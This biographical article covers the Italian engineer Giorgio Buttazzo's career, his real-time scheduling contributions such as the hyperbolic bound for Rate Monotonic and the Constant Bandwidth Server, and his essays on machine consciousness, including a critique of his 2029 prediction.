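# Giorgio Buttazzo: real-time systems engineer and writer on machine consciousness

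## Who is Giorgio Buttazzo, and what has his career been?

Giorgio Buttazzo is an Italian engineer and Full Professor of Computer Engineering at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a small public university in Pisa. He studies real-time computing, in which computers must deliver their results on time. He founded the Real-Time Systems Laboratory (ReTiS Lab) in Pisa and wrote the textbook *Hard Real-Time Computing Systems*, now in its fourth edition.

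Readers interested in AI tend to know Buttazzo for his work outside real-time systems. Since 2000 he has published essays arguing that nothing in principle prevents a machine from becoming conscious, and in 2023 he wrote on the risks and opportunities of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that matches human ability in all fields of knowledge. He continued his engineering research alongside this writing, and in 2023 he also published on train positioning, intrusion detection and memory access times in computer chips.

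### What "real-time" means

A real-time system is a computer system that must produce correct results by a set time. A car's airbag controller, for example, has a few hundredths of a second to read an acceleration sensor, decide whether the car is crashing and, if so, fire the bag. If it makes the right decision too late, the driver's head will already have hit the steering wheel. Engineers call this limit a hard deadline, which the system must never miss because doing so could cause serious harm. A video player also has a deadline for every frame, but a late frame only makes the picture stutter.

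In engineering, "real-time" means predictable, rather than fast or live as in everyday speech. Suppose an airbag controller must respond within 20 milliseconds. One controller usually takes 1 millisecond, but once in ten thousand times, when other programs are keeping the processor busy, it takes 80. Another always takes 15. Only the second is fit to go in a car, even though the first is far faster on average. Engineers in this field therefore care little about averages. They work from the longest time each program can take, and try to prove before the machine leaves the factory that every program will meet its deadlines.

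Many machines depend on such proofs. In *Strategic Directions in Real-Time and Embedded Systems*, the American computer scientist John Stankovic listed nuclear power plants, air-traffic control and the monitoring of intensive-care patients among the uses of real-time computing, and said that almost all safety-critical systems are real-time systems.

Buttazzo has also worked with neural networks on and off since 1990. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections from examples. Programmers don't write its rules line by line, as they would for the airbag's software.

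### Robots first

Buttazzo worked on robotic touch before he turned to real-time systems. He graduated in electronic engineering from the University of Pisa in 1985, according to the biography on the ReTiS Lab website. By that September he had co-written a conference paper on "active touch" with the roboticist Paolo Dario and three others. Active touch means learning about an object by moving a finger over it and pressing it, as people do, instead of waiting for contact.

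ReTiS Lab's *Giorgio Buttazzo's Awards* lists a fellowship he received in March 1986 from NATO's Scientific Affairs Division, through its panel on sensory systems for robot control. The fellowship may have helped pay for his time at the University of Pennsylvania in Philadelphia, where he took a master's degree in computer science in 1987. He then worked until 1988 at GRASP, the university's robotics laboratory, on active perception and real-time control. A robot with active perception moves its own sensors to get the information it lacks. Ruzena Bajcsy, who founded GRASP, helped develop the idea, and in 1986 Buttazzo, Bajcsy and Dario published a paper on exploring objects with a robot finger.

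Dario and Buttazzo described the finger in full in "An Anthropomorphic Robot Finger For Investigating Artificial Tactile Perception", published in 1987 in *The International Journal of Robotics Research*. It won a prize as the journal's best paper. Touch is hard to give a machine because very little of it comes from contact alone. A robot has to push on an object and compare the finger's travel with the force that builds up to judge hardness, and slide the fingertip along the surface and measure the vibration to judge roughness. Each task takes a small program that combines movement and measurement, and in 1988 Buttazzo presented "tactile subroutines" for hardness and roughness at an Italian robotics congress.

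Back in Pisa, he received his doctorate in computer engineering from Sant'Anna in 1991 and became an assistant professor there. The titles from around this time in ReTiS Lab's *Giorgio Buttazzo's Publications* are mostly about machines handling things, such as harvesting fruit and vegetables with a force sensor, laying tiles, and softening the impact when an arm hits a surface. He also worked with Benedetto Allotta and Felice Fanizza to build Mousebuster (1993), a robot that caught fast-moving objects by sight.

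A catch of that kind shows where the interest in timing comes from. A camera takes an image. A program finds the object in it, estimates the object's speed from earlier images, predicts where the object will be by the time the arm can get there, and sends commands to the motors, then repeats the cycle. A hypothetical object crossing a table at one metre per second moves ten centimetres in a tenth of a second. If the program always takes exactly a tenth of a second, the designer can have the arm aim ten centimetres ahead. But if the program takes anything from 0.02 to 0.12 seconds, depending on what else the processor is doing, the aim can be out by ten centimetres and the robot misses. A designer can correct for even a long delay if it is steady, but an unsteady delay is much worse, and a faster processor may not fix it.

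Ordinary operating systems do not guarantee limits on such delays. In 1993, the same year as Mousebuster, Buttazzo presented HARTIK, which he described as a real-time kernel for robotics applications. A kernel is the core of an operating system and decides which program the processor runs next. That year he also published his first paper on a scheduling rule, with Stankovic. The order of these titles suggests that he took up real-time theory because he needed it for robotics, though robotics soon became a minority of his work.

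He left Pisa in 1998 for the University of Pavia, where he was an associate professor until 2005. He taught real-time systems and computer architecture there and directed the computer science department's robotics laboratory. His first essays on machine consciousness date from these years. On his awards page, below the medals and prizes, he has posted a 2023 email from a former Pavia student under the heading "My best award". The student thanked him for lectures given twenty years earlier, including their digressions on jazz.

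After Pavia he returned to Sant'Anna as a full professor. He still holds that post, in the school's TeCIP Institute, which covers telecommunications, computing and photonics.

### The laboratory and the company

The ReTiS Lab says it was founded in 1993, when Buttazzo was an assistant professor. He now directs it. The lab has 50 people, including 6 faculty members, 7 research associates and 22 doctoral students; an older lab page listed 30 people. It studies scheduling, operating systems, embedded systems (computers built into other machines, such as cars or washing machines) and adaptive resource management, which shifts processor time and memory between programs as their needs change. In ArtistDesign, a European research network on embedded systems, the lab led a group of 20 universities, companies and research centres working on operating systems and networks.

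Several of the group's current projects concern railways. For RFI, the company that runs Italy's rail network, Buttazzo's group is developing a hard real-time kernel for secure railway systems and working on ways to prove that railway software will meet its deadlines. Hitachi Rail is funding a system that works out a train's position from several sensors at once. A train needs more than one because satellite signals fail in tunnels, and counting wheel turns gives the wrong distance when the wheels slip on wet rails. In 2023 Buttazzo and four co-authors published a way to reduce these errors with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and need no outside signal.

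Huawei also funds work on scheduling and security in computers that combine different kinds of processor, and Italian public money supports projects on the security of AI and self-driving vehicles and on a drone that monitors farmland. ReTiS Lab's *Industrial collaborations* also lists Airbus, Arm, Leonardo, Philips and Red Hat. The list doesn't show how much each partner did or paid, but it does show that this kind of research is useful to firms whose products can hurt people if the software is late.

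Buttazzo also co-founded Evidence, a company that grew out of Sant'Anna and sells such software. His biography gives the founding year as 2003, while Evidence Srl's *About Evidence* gives 2002. The company's main product is ERIKA Enterprise, a small real-time operating system for the computers inside cars and household appliances. The company calls it the first open-source system of its kind certified for the car market, and says that about a quarter of its staff hold doctorates in computer science or engineering.

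Huawei had bought the company by January 2020, when Claudio Scordino of Evidence gave a talk at HiPeRT Lab, a research group at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia. The lab's *Claudio Scordino Seminar* (2020) describes Evidence as "recently acquired by Huawei". Scordino told the group that Evidence was refocusing ERIKA. By 2021 the company's website described it as having a single shareholder, which is consistent with the purchase. The ReTiS Lab has since added another spin-off, Accelerat.

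### Offices and honours

Much of Buttazzo's standing among engineers comes from running the committees, conferences and journals through which the field decides what counts as a good result.

Buttazzo chaired the Technical Committee on Real-Time Systems of the IEEE, the international professional association of electrical and electronics engineers. The committee is the central body in real-time systems, and it organises conferences and gives the field's main awards. According to his own biography, he was chair from 2010 to 2012, but the service award he received for the role in 2014 covers only 2011 and 2012.

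He had chaired conferences for a decade before that. In computer science a paper at a good conference can count for as much as a journal article, so the programme chair, who organises the reviewing and decides which papers are accepted, has real influence. Buttazzo was programme chair of the IEEE Real-Time Systems Symposium in London in 2001 and of its European counterpart in Porto in 2003. In 2004 he was programme chair of a conference on embedded software and also its general chair, responsible for the whole event.

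Buttazzo was editor-in-chief of the journal *Real-Time Systems*, with the final say on what it published, for about fifteen years. He probably started in 2006. dblp's index of the journal's contents, *Real-Time Systems, Volume 32*, lists a February 2006 editorial signed by six people, including Buttazzo and Stankovic, which looks like a handover from one set of editors to the next. An older University of Pisa profile, *Giorgio Carlo Buttazzo*, shows that he held the post while he chaired the IEEE committee. He was still editor-in-chief in February 2021, when Song and Gill (2021) thanked him under that title in *Guest Editorial*. Luis Almeida had succeeded him by about 2024 and is the editor listed on the journal's current page, *Real-Time Systems*.

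The issue for which Song and Gill thanked Buttazzo grew out of a 2019 conference in Toulouse that had accepted 20 of the 37 papers it received. The guest editors invited longer versions of the best four, with new technical content. Each went through several rounds of revision and three more reviews, some by people who had never seen the paper. The editor-in-chief oversees such issues in addition to regular submissions. An associate editor has a narrower job, choosing reviewers for individual papers and recommending a decision. Buttazzo has done that for *IEEE Transactions on Industrial Informatics*, which gave him an award for it in 2011, and for *ACM Transactions on Cyber-Physical Systems*.

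In 2012 he became an IEEE Fellow "for contributions to dynamic scheduling algorithms in real-time systems". Fellow is the IEEE's highest grade of membership, and each year the IEEE may elect no more than one in a thousand of its voting members. In dynamic scheduling, the programs' order of priority changes while the system runs.

A year later the Technical Committee on Real-Time Systems gave him its award for technical achievement and leadership. The ReTiS Lab describes this as an annual prize, begun in 1999, for the researcher who has most distinguished himself in the field over the years. Tarek Abdelzaher, a professor at the University of Illinois, won the previous one, and there had been 14 recipients up to then, according to Siebel School's *A Lifetime of Achievement in Real-Time* (2013). Real-time computing is a small field, and Buttazzo had chaired the committee until the year before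 it honoured him. The Fellowship came from the wider IEEE, so it is perhaps the better measure of how engineers outside his speciality see him.

In 2021, Buttazzo received two awards for older papers. He shared a test-of-time award for a 2005 article, and he and Luca Abeni received TCRTS's *2021 RTSS Influential Paper Award* (2021) for a 1998 conference paper on running multimedia programs safely alongside hard real-time ones.

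As of late 2026, the ReTiS Lab still names him as its director. In January the lab announced that it ranked first in Europe for embedded and real-time systems on CSRankings, a site that counts papers at selective conferences. In October it reported in *Four RETIS members in the “World Top 2% Scientists” ranking* that Buttazzo had made that list for the seventh year running. Stanford University and the publisher Elsevier compile the list from citation figures, so it measures little besides how often other researchers cite a person.

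The more telling honour came in May, when he and five colleagues won an outstanding paper award at an IEEE symposium in Saint-Malo. It was his sixteenth paper prize, and the first was for the robot finger of 1987. The paper is about running deep neural networks on reconfigurable chips so that engineers can predict how long the networks will take.

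## What did he contribute to real-time computing?

Buttazzo's best-known results concern scheduling, which means deciding which task the processor runs at each moment. A task is a piece of a program, often run repeatedly at a fixed interval. For example, a single processor in a robot might have to read joint sensors every 5 milliseconds and process a camera image every 40, both on time.

In 1973 C. L. Liu and James Layland analysed two rules for making this choice. Rate Monotonic (RM) gives each task a fixed priority, which is higher for tasks with shorter periods. Earliest Deadline First (EDF) always runs the task whose deadline is nearest, so priorities change. EDF is the main example of the dynamic scheduling for which the IEEE made Buttazzo a Fellow. Under both rules a higher-priority task can preempt, or interrupt, a lower-priority one, which resumes later.

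Suppose task A needs 2 ms of processor time every 5 ms, and task B needs 4 ms every 7 ms. Each run must finish before the next is due. A task's utilisation is its longest running time divided by its period, so A's utilisation is 0.40 and B's is about 0.57. Together they need about 97% of the processor's time.

Under RM, A always has priority because its period is shorter. It runs from 0 to 2 ms. B then starts, and has done 3 of its 4 ms when A becomes ready again at 5 ms. A runs until 7 ms, and B finishes at 8 ms, 1 ms after its deadline. Under EDF, B keeps running at 5 ms because its deadline is at 7 ms and A's new one is at 10 ms. B finishes at 6 ms and A at 8 ms, both on time. The pattern repeats every 35 ms, during which EDF misses no deadlines and leaves the processor idle for only 1 ms.

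Liu and Layland showed that, for independent tasks on one processor with deadlines equal to periods, EDF meets every deadline as long as total utilisation is at most 1, and that no rule can do better. RM guarantees this for *n* tasks only up to a utilisation of *n*(2^(1/*n*) − 1), which is 0.828 for two tasks and falls towards 0.69 as the number of tasks grows. Above that limit, a set of tasks may still meet its deadlines, but its total utilisation isn't enough to prove it. A designer who needs proof may therefore have to leave almost a third of the processor unused.

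### A better test for Rate Monotonic

Enrico Bini, Giorgio Buttazzo and Giuseppe Buttazzo, a mathematician at the University of Pisa, found a test that wastes less processor capacity. They presented it in 2001 in *A Hyperbolic Bound for the Rate Monotonic Algorithm* and expanded on it in 2003 in *Rate Monotonic Analysis*. To apply it, an engineer adds 1 to each task's utilisation and multiplies the results. If the product is at most 2, rate monotonic scheduling will meet every deadline.

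Two tasks with utilisations of 0.60 and 0.24 have a total utilisation of 0.84, so the older limit of 0.828 cannot guarantee that they will meet their deadlines. But 1.60 × 1.24 is 1.984, just under the newer limit of 2, so they will.

The reasoning starts from the hardest case for RM, in which both tasks start together and the second run of the short-period task A exactly fills the time between the end of A's first period and B's deadline. If the periods are *T*A and *T*B, A's running time is therefore *T*B − *T*A. Dividing by *T*A shows that A's utilisation plus 1 equals *T*B/*T*A. B can run only in the gap between A's two runs, which lasts 2*T*A − *T*B, so B's utilisation plus 1 equals 2*T*A/*T*B. When these two expressions are multiplied, the periods cancel, leaving 2. Liu and Layland then looked for the periods that gave the lowest total utilisation. Bini and his co-authors left out that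 step, which produces a simple limit but discards what the designer knows about each task.

They also proved that nobody can improve the test using utilisations alone, because whenever the product exceeds 2, some choice of periods will make RM miss a deadline. The tasks in the first example have a product of 2.2, and their periods of 5 and 7 ms cause a missed deadline. If B instead ran for 5.7 ms every 10 ms, its utilisation would hardly change, but RM would meet every deadline, so a set that fails the test needs further analysis.

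Engineers can take that closer look with an exact test, but it is slow. Bini and colleagues estimated that, at 10 microseconds a step, the exact test would take a tenth of a second for 50 tasks, compared with half a millisecond for the older quick test. Their own test needs about as many steps as the quick one. Speed matters when tasks start and stop while the system runs, as in a radar that starts a new task for every target entering its range.

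In simulations with a million random task sets, the new test accepted more sets than the old limit did, and this advantage grew with the number of tasks, approaching about 41%. That gain is relative, because with many tasks both tests accept only a tiny share of the sets that EDF could run. The Italian group acknowledged that Oh and Son had independently published a similar test in 1995 for machines with several processors. The group added the proof that the test is the best possible of its kind, the comparison with other tests, and versions for tasks that share data.

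### The Constant Bandwidth Server

All these tests require each task's longest possible running time. For a video decoder, that figure is a poor guide because a complicated frame can take far longer than an average one. Buttazzo and Bini explained in *Optimal Dimensioning of a Constant Bandwidth Server* (2006) that planning for the worst frame wastes processor time, while planning for the average frame lets a slow one delay everything else.

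Luca Abeni and Buttazzo proposed a solution in 1998, the Constant Bandwidth Server (CBS). A "server" here is a bookkeeping mechanism inside the scheduler that gives a task a budget of processor time and a period. A video decoder with a budget of 4 ms and a period of 20 ms gets a fifth of the processor's time.

When a frame arrives, the server gives it a deadline 20 ms away, and EDF treats it like any other task. The budget falls as the decoder runs. When the budget reaches zero, the server refills it immediately but postpones the deadline by 20 ms. The decoder can keep running, but EDF now treats it as less urgent.

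If a difficult frame needs 10 ms, its deadline starts at 20 ms, then moves to 40 ms after the decoder has run for 4 ms and to 60 ms after it has run for 8 ms. A motor-control task with a deadline at 30 ms would wait for the first 4 ms, then run ahead of the decoder. If no other task is waiting, the decoder finishes after 10 ms. In the worst case, competition from other tasks delays the finish to 58 ms. The picture may stutter, but the motor still gets its commands on time, provided that the shares promised to all the tasks add up to no more than 1.

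Another rule stops a task from saving up unused processor time. Say the decoder pauses with 3 ms of budget left and wakes 5 ms before its old deadline. Using that budget before the deadline would take 60% of the processor, three times the decoder's share. In such cases, the server sets a new deadline a full period ahead and refills the budget.

As a result, each task behaves roughly as if it had a slower processor to itself. Engineers can check its timing without knowing how badly the other tasks might behave, which is very useful when different teams or companies write the tasks.

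Linux uses the method in its scheduling option SCHED_DEADLINE. The kernel documentation's *Deadline Task Scheduling* describes this option as basically EDF with a CBS added, and cites Abeni and Buttazzo's 1998 paper for it. Linux is stricter than the version above, because a task that has used its budget must normally wait until its current deadline before it can run again, even if the processor is free. The 10 ms frame would run for 4 ms, wait until 20 ms, run for another 4 ms, wait until 40 ms and finish at 42 ms at the earliest. Programmers can switch on a mechanism that lets tasks use time others have left idle.

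On machines with several processors, Linux's check on total load limits how late tasks can be, but it does not guarantee that they will meet every deadline.

RTEMS, a real-time operating system, also offers the method, as its *Constant Bandwidth Server Scheduler API* describes. When TCRTS honoured the 1998 paper in 2021, it cited the server's "pioneering role" in the development of EDF-based scheduling. Of Buttazzo's scheduling methods, this one probably has the widest practical reach, since Linux runs on so many machines.

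### Tasks as springs

A server limits the effect of a task that occasionally runs too long, but it doesn't help much when the tasks' normal demands add up to more than the processor can handle. In that case, plain EDF slows every task by the same factor. At a total utilisation of 1.2, a task that should run every 10 ms runs every 12 ms on average, whether it steers a robot or updates a display.

Buttazzo, Giuseppe Lipari and Abeni proposed in 1998 that designers should choose which tasks slow down. They developed the idea further with Marco Caccamo in *Elastic scheduling for flexible workload management* (2002), which describes tasks as springs. A spring's length is the task's utilisation, and its elasticity is how readily that utilisation can be reduced. The springs, placed end to end, must fit into a box whose length is the load the processor can carry. If they are too long, the scheduler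 compresses them, usually by lengthening the tasks' periods.

For example, two tasks that each run for 6 ms every 10 ms have a utilisation of 0.6 each, or 1.2 in total. EDF can schedule a total of at most 1.0, so utilisation has to fall by 0.2. If the tasks' elasticities are 1 and 3, a quarter of the reduction comes from the first task and three quarters from the second. The first task's utilisation falls by 0.05 to 0.55, and its period grows to about 10.9 ms. The second's falls by 0.15 to 0.45, and its period grows to about 13.3 ms.

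Each task also has a minimum utilisation, below which it does not work properly. Suppose the second task must run at least every 12.5 ms. Its utilisation can then fall only to 0.48, so the first task's must fall to 0.52. These minimums slow the calculation, because whenever one task reaches its limit, the scheduler must divide the remaining cut again among the others. In the original method, the number of steps can grow with the square of the number of tasks.

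More than 25 years after the first paper, Sudvarg, Gill and Baruah (2025) eliminated most of that computation in *Improved Elastic Scheduling Algorithms for Implicit-Deadline Tasks*. They sort the tasks by how much compression each can take before reaching its minimum, and then need only one pass through the list. They also give faster methods for several processors.

The designer still has to choose the elasticities. The mathematics determines how the cut is divided once they are set, but not whether a camera's elasticity should be three times a wheel sensor's.

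### "Judgment Day"

Although EDF can use the whole processor, most engineers went on using RM. They believed that RM was easier to implement and analyse, took less processor time, failed more predictably under overload and caused less jitter (variation in a task's timing from one run to the next). Buttazzo examined these beliefs in *Rate Monotonic vs. EDF*, a 2003 conference paper subtitled "Judgment Day", and in a longer journal version of 2005. He used known theorems where he could, small counterexamples where one was enough to refute a general claim, and simulations for the rest.

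He granted that EDF has to calculate a new deadline every time a task starts a run, which RM does not. But RM interrupts tasks more often, and each interruption takes time because the processor has to switch tasks. In simulations with ten tasks, interruptions under RM rose steadily with the load, while under EDF they fell at high loads. Brun, Guo and Ren, in *A Note on the EDF Preemption Behavior in “Rate Monotonic vs. EDF”*, later objected that each simulation lasted 1,000 time units, only a small part of the time such schedules take to repeat, so the figures describe the start of each schedule better than its long-run behaviour.

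Many engineers thought that during an overload under RM, the task with the longest period would always miss its deadline first. Buttazzo gave a counterexample with four tasks whose periods are 5, 9, 20 and 30. When the first task runs too long twice, the task with period 9 misses its deadline and the one with period 30 does not. RM does protect a task from overruns by lower-priority tasks, but under EDF an overrun can affect any task. If the overload is permanent, RM can stop the lowest-priority tasks altogether, whereas EDF slows all tasks. Buttazzo held that which behaviour is better depends on the application.

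The results for jitter are similar. In an example with three tasks, the time they took to finish varied by 0, 2 and 8 units under RM and by 1, 2 and 3 under EDF. RM kept the most important task regular but made the least important one more irregular than EDF did. Simulations showed the same tendency at high loads, and little difference between RM and EDF when the load was below about 0.7.

EDF is also easier to analyse when deadlines equal periods, since an engineer only has to add up the utilisations. With shorter deadlines, exact tests for both rules become slow, and the EDF test takes more steps on average.

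Buttazzo agreed that RM had a real advantage in implementation. Most commercial real-time kernels in 2005 offered a limited number of fixed priority levels, typically no more than 256. With RM, a programmer assigns each task a level once. With EDF, the program must keep translating deadlines into levels, and it has to renumber tasks if a new deadline falls between two on neighbouring levels. A kernel with built-in support for deadlines avoids this problem, but few had it. Buttazzo named five research kernels that did, three of which, including HARTIK and ERIKA, came from his own circle.

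Industry had other reasons to stay with fixed priorities. RM's preferential treatment of some tasks suits a machine in which one task matters far more than the rest. Engineers also knew RM's standard methods for sharing data safely between tasks, and some wrongly believed that EDF had no equivalent. Mossé, Baker and colleagues, including Buttazzo and Stankovic, reported in *Fixed or dynamic priority?* (2004) that there was no general agreement in the field about which approach suited which system.

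"Judgment Day" showed that several common objections to EDF were false as general claims, but it did not show that EDF is better for every machine. The argument continued, and in 2021 Vardanega's *Removing bias from the judgment day* presented a toolbox for comparing the two rules by measuring them on a small runtime system for embedded processors.

### The textbook

Buttazzo published an Italian book on real-time systems, *Sistemi in Tempo Reale*, in 1995. *Hard Real-Time Computing Systems* followed in English in 1997, with new editions in 2005 and 2011, according to ReTiS Lab's list of his publications. The fourth edition came out in 2024.

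Buttazzo's *Hard Real-Time Computing Systems* is for advanced students and for engineers who build such systems. The third edition begins with basic concepts and tasks that arrive irregularly, then turns to periodic tasks in its fourth chapter. That chapter starts with timeline scheduling, the older practice of fixing every task's place in a table before the machine runs. This method is simple and regular, but one late task can delay all those after it, and a small change to one task's period may force engineers to redo the table. The chapter then covers Rate Monotonic (RM) and Earliest Deadline First (EDF), followed by Deadline Monotonic, a relative of RM for tasks whose deadlines are shorter than their periods. For each method, Buttazzo gives a test to check whether a set of tasks will meet its deadlines.

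Later chapters cover servers, shared data, overload and kernel design. Readers learn the limits that the elastic model must stay within before they reach it in chapter 9.

University teachers and researchers use the book. A scheduling lecture at TU Dresden recommends the third edition and lists "Judgment Day" as further reading. The book is sometimes more reliable than the original papers. For their 2025 comparison, Sudvarg and colleagues took Buttazzo's elastic algorithm from the textbook, where he had corrected and improved the version he first published.

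## How did he come to write about machine consciousness?

Buttazzo published his first essay on machine consciousness in 2000, in a book about robots in the cinema. He had worked on neural networks ten years earlier, and he knew science-fiction films well. He does not explain in any of his essays what drew him to the subject, so his publications are the best guide.

### Simulated brains

In 1990, a year before he received his doctorate, Buttazzo co-wrote two papers on simulating networks of brain cells. One presented Braintracer, a software package for simulating complex neural networks, and the other was about "biologically inspired" networks. His co-authors on both included Giulio Tononi, who had recently completed a doctorate in neuroscience at Sant'Anna.

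Tononi later devised integrated information theory (IIT), which ties consciousness to how far a system works as a single whole. It is now one of the best-known scientific theories of consciousness. Buttazzo's co-author is certainly the same Tononi, because the publication list of the Cirelli-Tononi Lab in Wisconsin includes his two papers with Buttazzo and the 2004 paper that set out the theory. He had taken up the subject before he worked with Buttazzo. Tononi (2024), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists a 1985 medical thesis on the relation between consciousness and the brain.

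Tononi held a post at Sant'Anna from 1992 to 1998 alongside his work in America, so he could have given Buttazzo the idea in conversation. But there is no evidence that they discussed it, and Buttazzo cites nothing by Tononi in his essays of 2000, 2001 and 2008.

Buttazzo's other early work on neural networks was closer to robotics. In 1991 he published on tracking moving objects by unsupervised learning, in which a network finds patterns without being given the right answers. Papers from 1993 and 1994 dealt with learning from failure. A program that learns to balance a pole this way gets no feedback on individual moves, only a signal that the pole has fallen, and has to work out which moves caused the fall. After that, the ReTiS Lab's publication list has no more neural network titles until after 2000. His own research in that period was mostly on scheduling, so the essays did not grow directly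 out of his laboratory work.

### From the film festival to a medical journal

The Berlin International Film Festival devoted its 2000 retrospective to artificial humans, and Buttazzo wrote a chapter for the accompanying book. *Can a Machine Ever Become Self-aware?* (Buttazzo, 2000) starts from *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, the 1991 film in which a military computer called Skynet becomes self-aware and attacks humanity. He thought that film robots reflect people's wish for an indestructible body and their fear that their technology will get out of control. He asked whether a real machine could become self-aware, and when.

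His answer to "when" was 2029, and he pointed out that this was also the date in the film. The dates match only loosely, because the film sets its war between humans and robots in 2029 but Skynet becomes self-aware in 1997. Buttazzo evidently liked the film, because he later gave his paper comparing RM and EDF the film's subtitle, "Judgment Day".

He expanded the chapter into *Artificial Consciousness* (Buttazzo, 2001), published in the magazine *IEEE Computer* in July 2001, adding much more philosophy and a defence of the date. An Italian version appeared in March 2002 in the first issue of the computing magazine *Mondo Digitale*. For the magazine's hundredth issue, the editors asked him to look back on that article (Mondo Digitale, 2023). He wrote that its aim had been to show that no conceptual obstacle prevents conscious machines, and that simple logic and scientific evidence easily refute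 the criticisms. This is bolder than the essays, whose arguments depend on several large assumptions.

The last of the four, *Artificial consciousness* (Buttazzo, 2008), appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. He arranged it as a series of "hazardous" questions and answers and reused much of the earlier text.

The essays give reasons why someone might build a conscious machine. Buttazzo put human curiosity first. He also hoped that people could move their minds into artificial brains and so escape death, and that these new beings could travel to other planets as transmitted information. By 2008 he thought curiosity made conscious machines unavoidable. All three English essays end with the worry that the real problem will be keeping the technology under control.

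### Why a machine might be conscious

Buttazzo was interested in strong artificial consciousness, meaning real conscious experience in a machine rather than a simulation of conscious behaviour. In 2008 he explained the difference by comparing an artificial flower, which only looks like a flower, with artificial light, which is real light produced by a bulb. He wanted to know whether artificial consciousness could be real in the way that artificial light is.

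Buttazzo wrote in 2001 that the most common objection to machine consciousness is that computers work automatically and therefore cannot have creativity, emotions or free will. He described the objection with the sentence "A computer, like a washing machine, is a slave operated by its components." Wikipedia's article on artificial consciousness has quoted this sentence as if it were his own view, but he answered the objection in the next paragraph.

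His answer was that brains work automatically too. Each nerve cell responds to its inputs according to fixed laws, yet people feel happiness, fall in love and behave irrationally. So something made of automatic parts may still have feelings. This is a good reply to the washing-machine objection, but to show that a computer could have feelings, Buttazzo also needed to explain where consciousness comes from.

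Buttazzo argued that consciousness emerges when many simple parts work together in a sufficiently complex and organised way. He borrowed an example from Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote about minds and machines, in which an ant colony builds a nest even though no single ant has a plan of it. Similarly, the dots in a digital photograph can together form a face. Buttazzo thought that consciousness belongs to the whole network of neurons in the same way, and not to any one of them.

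These examples show that a whole can have properties its parts lack. But anyone can see the face in the photograph, whereas Buttazzo held that nobody can observe consciousness from outside, even in a close friend. We assume our friends are conscious because they behave as we do and have similar brains. A machine might behave like us without having a similar brain, and then we wouldn't know whether it was conscious. Buttazzo also didn't explain what kind of organisation is enough for consciousness.

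He also saw no reason why only living cells should be able to produce a mind. Aircraft fly although they are made of different materials from birds, and he argued that what matters is how a system processes information. He agreed that a simulated thunderstorm is not a thunderstorm, but he thought a simulated neural network was more like a calculator program on a PC, which does real sums just as a pocket calculator does.

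Much of the argument depends on that comparison. A good enough simulation of a brain will be conscious if being conscious is like adding, but if it is more like raining, the simulation will only describe consciousness without being conscious. Buttazzo chose the calculator because he assumed that consciousness is a product of information processing, which his critics dispute.

He spent more effort on dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the brain. If the mind is separate, he asked, how does it move the atoms that make a nerve cell fire? Why do drugs and electrodes in the brain produce thoughts, and why does conscious behaviour change when surgeons remove part of a diseased brain? These are serious problems for dualism, but someone can reject it and still doubt that a computer could be conscious. Buttazzo accepted that anyone who believes consciousness comes from God will reject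 the idea of a conscious machine. For everyone else, he concluded only that the possibility "remains open".

Buttazzo seems to have changed his mind about whether a conventional computer could be conscious. In 2000 he treated it as agreed that computers built on "classical processing paradigms" could not be self-aware, and asked whether a neural network might be different. A year later he dropped that statement and argued that a sequential machine, which carries out instructions one after another, could be conscious. He reasoned that most artificial neural networks already ran as simulations on sequential computers, and that if a network built in hardware could be conscious, so could its simulation.

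The change may be smaller than it looks. He may have used "classical" to mean programs whose rules people write by hand, not the computers that run them. Even in 2000 he was calculating how much memory an ordinary PC would need to simulate a brain, which makes little sense if he thought no ordinary computer could ever be conscious.

### Fast minds and slow minds

Buttazzo drew on his field, real-time systems, when he asked whether a mind has to run at a particular speed. In 2001 he wrote that experiments on real-time control systems suggest that speed matters for meeting the time limits of the physical world, but should not affect the result of a computation. For example, an airbag controller with a much slower processor would still reach the right decision, but too late.

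He applied the same reasoning to the brain. If all our neurons slowed down by the same factor, the world would look like a sped-up film. We probably wouldn't survive for long, but we might still be conscious. Equal slowing matters because when several tasks share data, slowing only one of them can change the order in which they read and write it, and so change the result. If everything slows by the same factor, the order stays the same.

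In 2008 Buttazzo no longer mentioned the experiments and wrote only that "intuition suggests" that consciousness does not depend on speed. Cities and their roads look rather like nerve cells and their connections when seen from an aeroplane at night, and he also wondered whether a very slow mind could emerge from human society as a whole. People and vehicles would carry its signals, so one simple thought might take days or months.

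He also wondered how time would feel to a simulated brain that thinks millions of times faster than ours, since electronic circuits respond about a million times faster than neurons. A fly may already see the hand trying to swat it as moving in slow motion.

Neville Holmes, a computer scientist at the University of Tasmania, replied to Buttazzo in *I'm Conscious, You're Faking*, which *IEEE Computer* published in May 2002. He objected that Buttazzo had confused the speed of a single component with the rate at which the whole system handles data. He added that a fly dodges quickly partly because its nerve signals travel only a short distance.

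Buttazzo's own figures support Holmes on the first point. He assumed that a brain has 10^15 connections that can all work at the same time. A sequential computer has to update them one by one. At a nanosecond each, a single round would take a million seconds, or more than eleven days. Neurons respond within a few milliseconds, so the simulated mind would be hundreds of millions of times slower than a human one unless engineers divided the work among a huge number of processors.

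### The 2029 calculation

Buttazzo tried to work out the earliest date at which machine consciousness might be possible, assuming that the machine must be at least as complex as a human brain. He did not claim to know when a machine would become conscious.

He assumed the brain has 10^12 neurons with about 1,000 connections each, which makes 10^15 connections. A program can store the strength of each connection in 4 bytes of memory, so all of them need 4 × 10^15 bytes. Adding some space for the states of the neurons brought his estimate to about 5 × 10^15 bytes, or 5 million gigabytes.

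Between 1980 and 2000, the memory of a typical PC had grown tenfold every four years. He expressed this trend in a formula:

year = 1966 + 4 log₁₀(bytes)

The logarithm of 5 × 10^15 is about 15.7. Four times that is 62.8, which gives a date near the end of 2028, which he rounded to 2029. In 2000 he had assumed 8 million gigabytes, which puts the date in the second half of 2029.

Buttazzo called this condition necessary but not sufficient. A computer with that much memory would not "magically" become self-aware, because scientists would also have to understand neural networks and brains much better. He did not think anyone could predict when they would. He mentioned that the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had reached similar dates.

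The trend did not last. For 2026 the formula gives a PC with a million gigabytes of memory, but a typical new one has 16 or 32. The formula was already far too high when Buttazzo reprinted it in 2008, giving about 32 gigabytes for a year when new PCs usually had 2 to 4. From 1998 to 2026, PC memory grew tenfold only about every 13 years, and at that rate a PC would not have 5 million gigabytes until the 2090s.

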